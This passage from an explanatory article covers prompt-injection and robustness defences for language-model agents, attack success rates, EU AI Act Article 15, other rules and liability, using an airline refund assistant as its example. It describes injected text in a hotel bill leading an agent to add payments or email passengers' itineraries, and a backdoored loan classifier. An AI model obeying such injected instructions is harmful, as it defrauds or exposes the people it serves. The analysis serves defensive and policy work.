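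Better ways of removing the noise before classification have made these certificates more useful. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified correct labels for 71% of images on a standard test, but only for changes up to size 0.5. For text, researchers have certified some systems against limited changes, such as a few swapped words or a short string added to a harmful request. None of these certificates would cover an attacker who writes an entire message.

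For agents, guarantees about actions are more practical than guarantees about outputs. CaMeL can't guarantee that the quarantined model will read a bill correctly, but it can guarantee that no injection in the bill, whatever its length or wording, will add a payment step to the plan.

### Can training solve prompt injection?

Security engineers disagree about whether developers will ever solve prompt injection inside the model or will always have to contain it in the surrounding system. David C, writing for the NCSC, thinks it may never be fully mitigated. He contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers can prevent completely by keeping commands and data separate. Language models don't keep them separate because they only predict the next token, so he calls the models "inherently confusable". He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not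 be a good use for a language model.

Willison adds that in security, a defence that works 99% of the time is a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. The record of published defences supports him. Meta-SecAlign, for example, looked strong until somebody designed an attack for it.

*SecPO* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that training can make a model more resistant to attack. It describes training a model on strong attacks that an automated attacker generates during the training, an approach that Nasr and colleagues say gave image classifiers meaningful robustness. The highest success rate among three leading adaptive attacks was 13.3% against this model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The leading commercial models have also improved, and single attempts against some of them now rarely succeed.

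Optimists can also answer the argument about tokens by pointing out that a model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data might still learn a very reliable one, just as it learns grammar without built-in rules. Damianakis and Psounis cite research in which a model internally represented injected text as the user's own words when the text imitated the user's style, even if it appeared inside markers for tool results. The more the model confused the two, the more likely the attack was to succeed. This shows how weak the markers are, but it also gives developers a specific confusion to measure and correct. A contained model still needs to resist attacks, because the quarantined model can still misreport the hotel bill.

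The two sides partly mean different things by "solved". The NCSC's argument gives a good reason to doubt that training will ever provide a guarantee like the one for databases, but it doesn't rule out an attack success rate low enough for many uses. If the airline received 20 attack messages a day and each had a 0.2% chance of success, one would succeed about every 25 days. The airline could accept that if each success cost it at most $200, but not if each exposed every passenger's itinerary.

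Better tests could settle much of the practical question. Jain, Hartmann and Li found in *Adaptive Adversaries* that attacks on leading models succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt, but in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds, as the attacker learned from each response. The optimists' case would be much stronger if the success rate stayed near zero after thousands of rounds against skilled people who knew the defence and used techniques absent from its training. The results would have to hold for several years and across several models, while the models continued to complete ordinary tasks. SecPO is a good candidate for such a test because its code, training data and weights have been released by its developers. If new attacks keep breaking each defence soon after its release, as they did with Meta-SecAlign, the NCSC's view will look increasingly sound. Even after a long run of failed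 attacks, a guarantee would still require a proof about the model or a design that separates instructions from data.

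## What laws and standards require

No developer can guarantee that a language model will resist attack, so legislators have had to decide how much security to require. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, sets the most detailed requirements.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications, rates people's credit or controls safety in transport networks. Airline refunds are not among them, so the refund assistant almost certainly falls outside Article 15. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the bank that buys a classifier for loan applications would be using a high-risk system.

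*Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. Consistency here refers to the level of performance. If the bank's system is right about 95% of applicants in both January and December, it is consistent in this sense, even if two people with the same finances get different answers. The clause does not require that anyone be able to predict a particular decision.

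The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example by having a backup plan. The requirement on attacks is firmer. The system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how it is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. But the solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and specific measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality are required only "where appropriate".

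The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the robustness and cybersecurity levels that the provider tested. Buyers can therefore compare products, but the Act sets no minimum for any of these figures. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists suitable accuracy thresholds, thorough robustness testing and strong security among the points that must be judged in context rather than with a yes or no. A provider that judges wrongly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

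In a 2026 amendment to the Act, the EU's legislators listed "unpredictable model behaviour" and vulnerability to third-party attacks as separate risks. They did not adopt the idea that predictable outputs protect a system from compromise. Separating the two risks seems right, because the bank's classifier could be perfectly predictable on ordinary applications and still approve anyone who knew the secret final digits.

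### A postponed duty and missing standards

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market, so a supplier that sold its loan classifier to one bank in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies to others for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives suppliers some reason to keep patching an old design when a new one would be safer, though they would presumably lose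 customers if the old one kept failing.

Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

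They have since finished one, EN 18286, which Digital Policy Alert lists as taking legal effect on 14 October 2026. But as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains, it covers a provider's quality management system, which is the subject of a different article. No harmonised standard yet sets out how providers can satisfy Article 15. Work on a separate accuracy standard began only in August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

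The cybersecurity standard is further along. The public could comment on a draft until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't name. It has clauses on how much testers should assume an attacker knows, on red-team testing (attacks by people working for the defender) and on acceptance criteria. It is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate these risks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation.

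The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC may skip the usual formal vote on a standard to save time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If they do skip the vote, comments on the draft have to wait for the next version, so the standard might take effect with a gap that a security researcher had already spotted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called in November 2026 for more openness about how these standards are written.

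Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thought it demanded too little could also complain that the amendments only delayed the problem, since they left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

The amendment makes another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements more visible. A high-risk system is deemed to meet them if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The first standard for that law appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The law also requires manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment, to sell only products without known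 exploitable vulnerabilities. A strict reading could keep almost every language-model agent off the market, because the whole industry knows about prompt injection. Regulators will probably apply the rule only to specific flaws that a manufacturer could have fixed.

### Rules elsewhere

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Principle 1.4 is the closest to the safety and security principle in the codes of ethics. It calls for AI systems that work appropriately and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. It also calls for ways to override, repair or retire a system that might cause undue harm.

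The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is more practical. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. One provision applies least privilege to an AI system's connections with other systems, which would matter a great deal to the airline. ETSI, another European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. But EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

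US federal policy for private companies has relied largely on voluntary guidance. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. The White House budget office gave federal agencies firmer instructions in April 2025. It told them to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it didn't meet the minimum practices, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

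China already has binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public, and TC260-003, a 2024 document from its cybersecurity standards committee, sets out the technical requirements behind them. A provider must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. These requirements mainly concern forbidden content, and testing with a fixed bank of questions reveals little about how a model would respond to an attacker who invents new ones. In November 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency intends to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, but this plan doesn't impose any requirements yet.

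| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | What proof it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Technical documents and a conformity assessment, which most providers of the listed uses carry out themselves |
| OECD principle 1.4 | No | Governments, and organisations that build or run AI | None |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No, unless a contract or another rule adopts them | Developers, operators and those who control data | Records of threats, risks and security tests |
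| NIST framework | No | Any organisation | None, though it recommends measurements |
| US budget office memo | Yes | Federal agencies | Tests before use, impact assessments and monitoring |
| China's current rules | Yes | Public generative AI services | Security assessments, and filing with the regulator for many services |
| China's November plan | Not yet | To be decided | To be decided |

### What a failure rate would take to prove

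Some older industries have much more exact targets. Under American and European rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a "major" but survivable failure about one in 100,000. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, has four levels for equipment that runs continuously. The loosest requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the strictest fewer than one per 100 million.

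If a regulator required the airline to show that its assistant pays the wrong person on fewer than 1 in 100,000 claims, 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent claims without a failure, by the same calculation that gave three million tests for a one-in-a-million trigger. At 2,000 claims a day, that is 150 days of claims, and someone would have to establish the right answer to each one. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 474,000. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in a million, ten times better than the rule requires, would still have a 26% chance of failing the test by making at least one error in 300,000 claims.

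All this is expensive but possible. However, the calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the same mix of claims, and an attacker breaks that assumption. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean one wrong payment every 50 days, but an attacker who had found a message that works could send it 50 times in a morning. The failure rate per claim would then depend mostly on how often the attacker sent it, and testing 300,000 honest claims would not have revealed the weakness.

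Replacing the honest claims with 300,000 attacks doesn't solve this either, because automated attackers tend to reuse a few tricks and the airline might miss the one that matters.

The aviation rules are only a partial counterexample, because regulators don't ask for a measured failure rate for aircraft software. Showing by testing alone that a failure has a probability below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Regulators instead accept software on evidence of how engineers specified, reviewed and tested it, usually under DO-178C, a standard that is stricter where a failure would be worse. For deliberate electronic interference, the European rule, CS 25.1319, requires manufacturers to identify and assess the security risks and mitigate them "as necessary", which is much like "appropriate".

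Resistance to attack can be measured in time. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-30 if skilled testers with tools such as drills and saws can't open it in 30 minutes of work. A regulator could similarly require that an agent withstand, say, 500 hours of attack by people who know its defences. This would be much more informative than a success rate against old attacks. But an agent's rating could become worthless as soon as somebody published a message that defeats the agent, because anyone could copy the message and send it in seconds, whereas a burglar who learns how to open a safe still needs half an hour for each one.

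### Sound processes and limited losses

If nobody can prove a failure rate, rules could instead require sound processes and limits on the harm a failure can cause. The UK code mostly takes this approach. Its defenders can point out that aircraft software has a very good safety record without a measured failure rate, and that a process can adapt to new attacks without waiting for legislators to change a number in the law.

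The objection to requiring a process is that a company can follow it without becoming secure. In September 2013, the American retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard. Within three months, thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. The same could easily happen with AI. A provider that used one of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke could, in good faith, have included the defence's original test results in its technical documents. Most providers of listed high-risk systems assess themselves, so the product could have gone on sale without any outsider questioning those results.

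Limits on losses don't have this weakness, because an inspector can check them without guessing how clever attackers are. Suppose the payment program stops automatic refunds for the day once they reach $500,000. An attacker who controlled all the assistant's decisions could take no more than that before a person intervened. But honest passengers would reach the limit by noon on stormy days, and an attacker might reach it deliberately to stop everyone else's refunds. A cap also does little against harms that money can't reverse, such as the release of a passenger's itinerary.

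A rule that combined the two would be better than either. It could require the operator to state the most an attacker could gain from full control of the model, and to show that something outside the model enforces that limit. For the remaining risk, it could require tests by independent people who know how the defence works, and publication of the number of attempts as well as successes. The word "appropriate" in Article 15 is broad enough to cover these requirements, so a good cybersecurity standard could add most of the substance the article lacks. Under a weak standard, providers could be presumed compliant after addressing only a list of old attacks.

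### Who pays when an outsider caused the harm

The stranger who committed fraud on Wednesday should repay the money, but the airline may never find them. The passenger whose refund went to the wrong card did nothing wrong and is generally still owed the money, because paying a thief doesn't settle the airline's debt to the passenger. The airline therefore bears the loss unless its insurance covers it or its contract with the model's supplier requires the supplier to share it.

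In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about C$812. No outsider had interfered with that chatbot, but the same argument would probably also fail for an airline whose chatbot had followed a stranger's instructions.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer's liability also isn't reduced when a third party contributes to the damage, for example by exploiting a security flaw that made the product defective. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car through such a flaw, the people injured can claim full compensation from the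 manufacturer.

The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover a stolen refund. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, then announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Purely financial losses fall mostly under each country's contract and negligence law.

Personal data has its own rules, which apply to the airline whether or not its assistant is high-risk. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires security "appropriate" to the risk. The EU's highest court applied that standard in December 2023, in a case where hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on millions of people. It ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. To avoid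 paying compensation, the organisation must also show that it was in no way responsible for the damage, and the fact that outsiders caused it isn't enough.

If hidden text in a hotel bill made an airline's AI assistant email out other passengers' itineraries, the airline would have to explain to a court why an assistant that reads files from strangers could look up those itineraries. The airline would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published a warning about such attacks.
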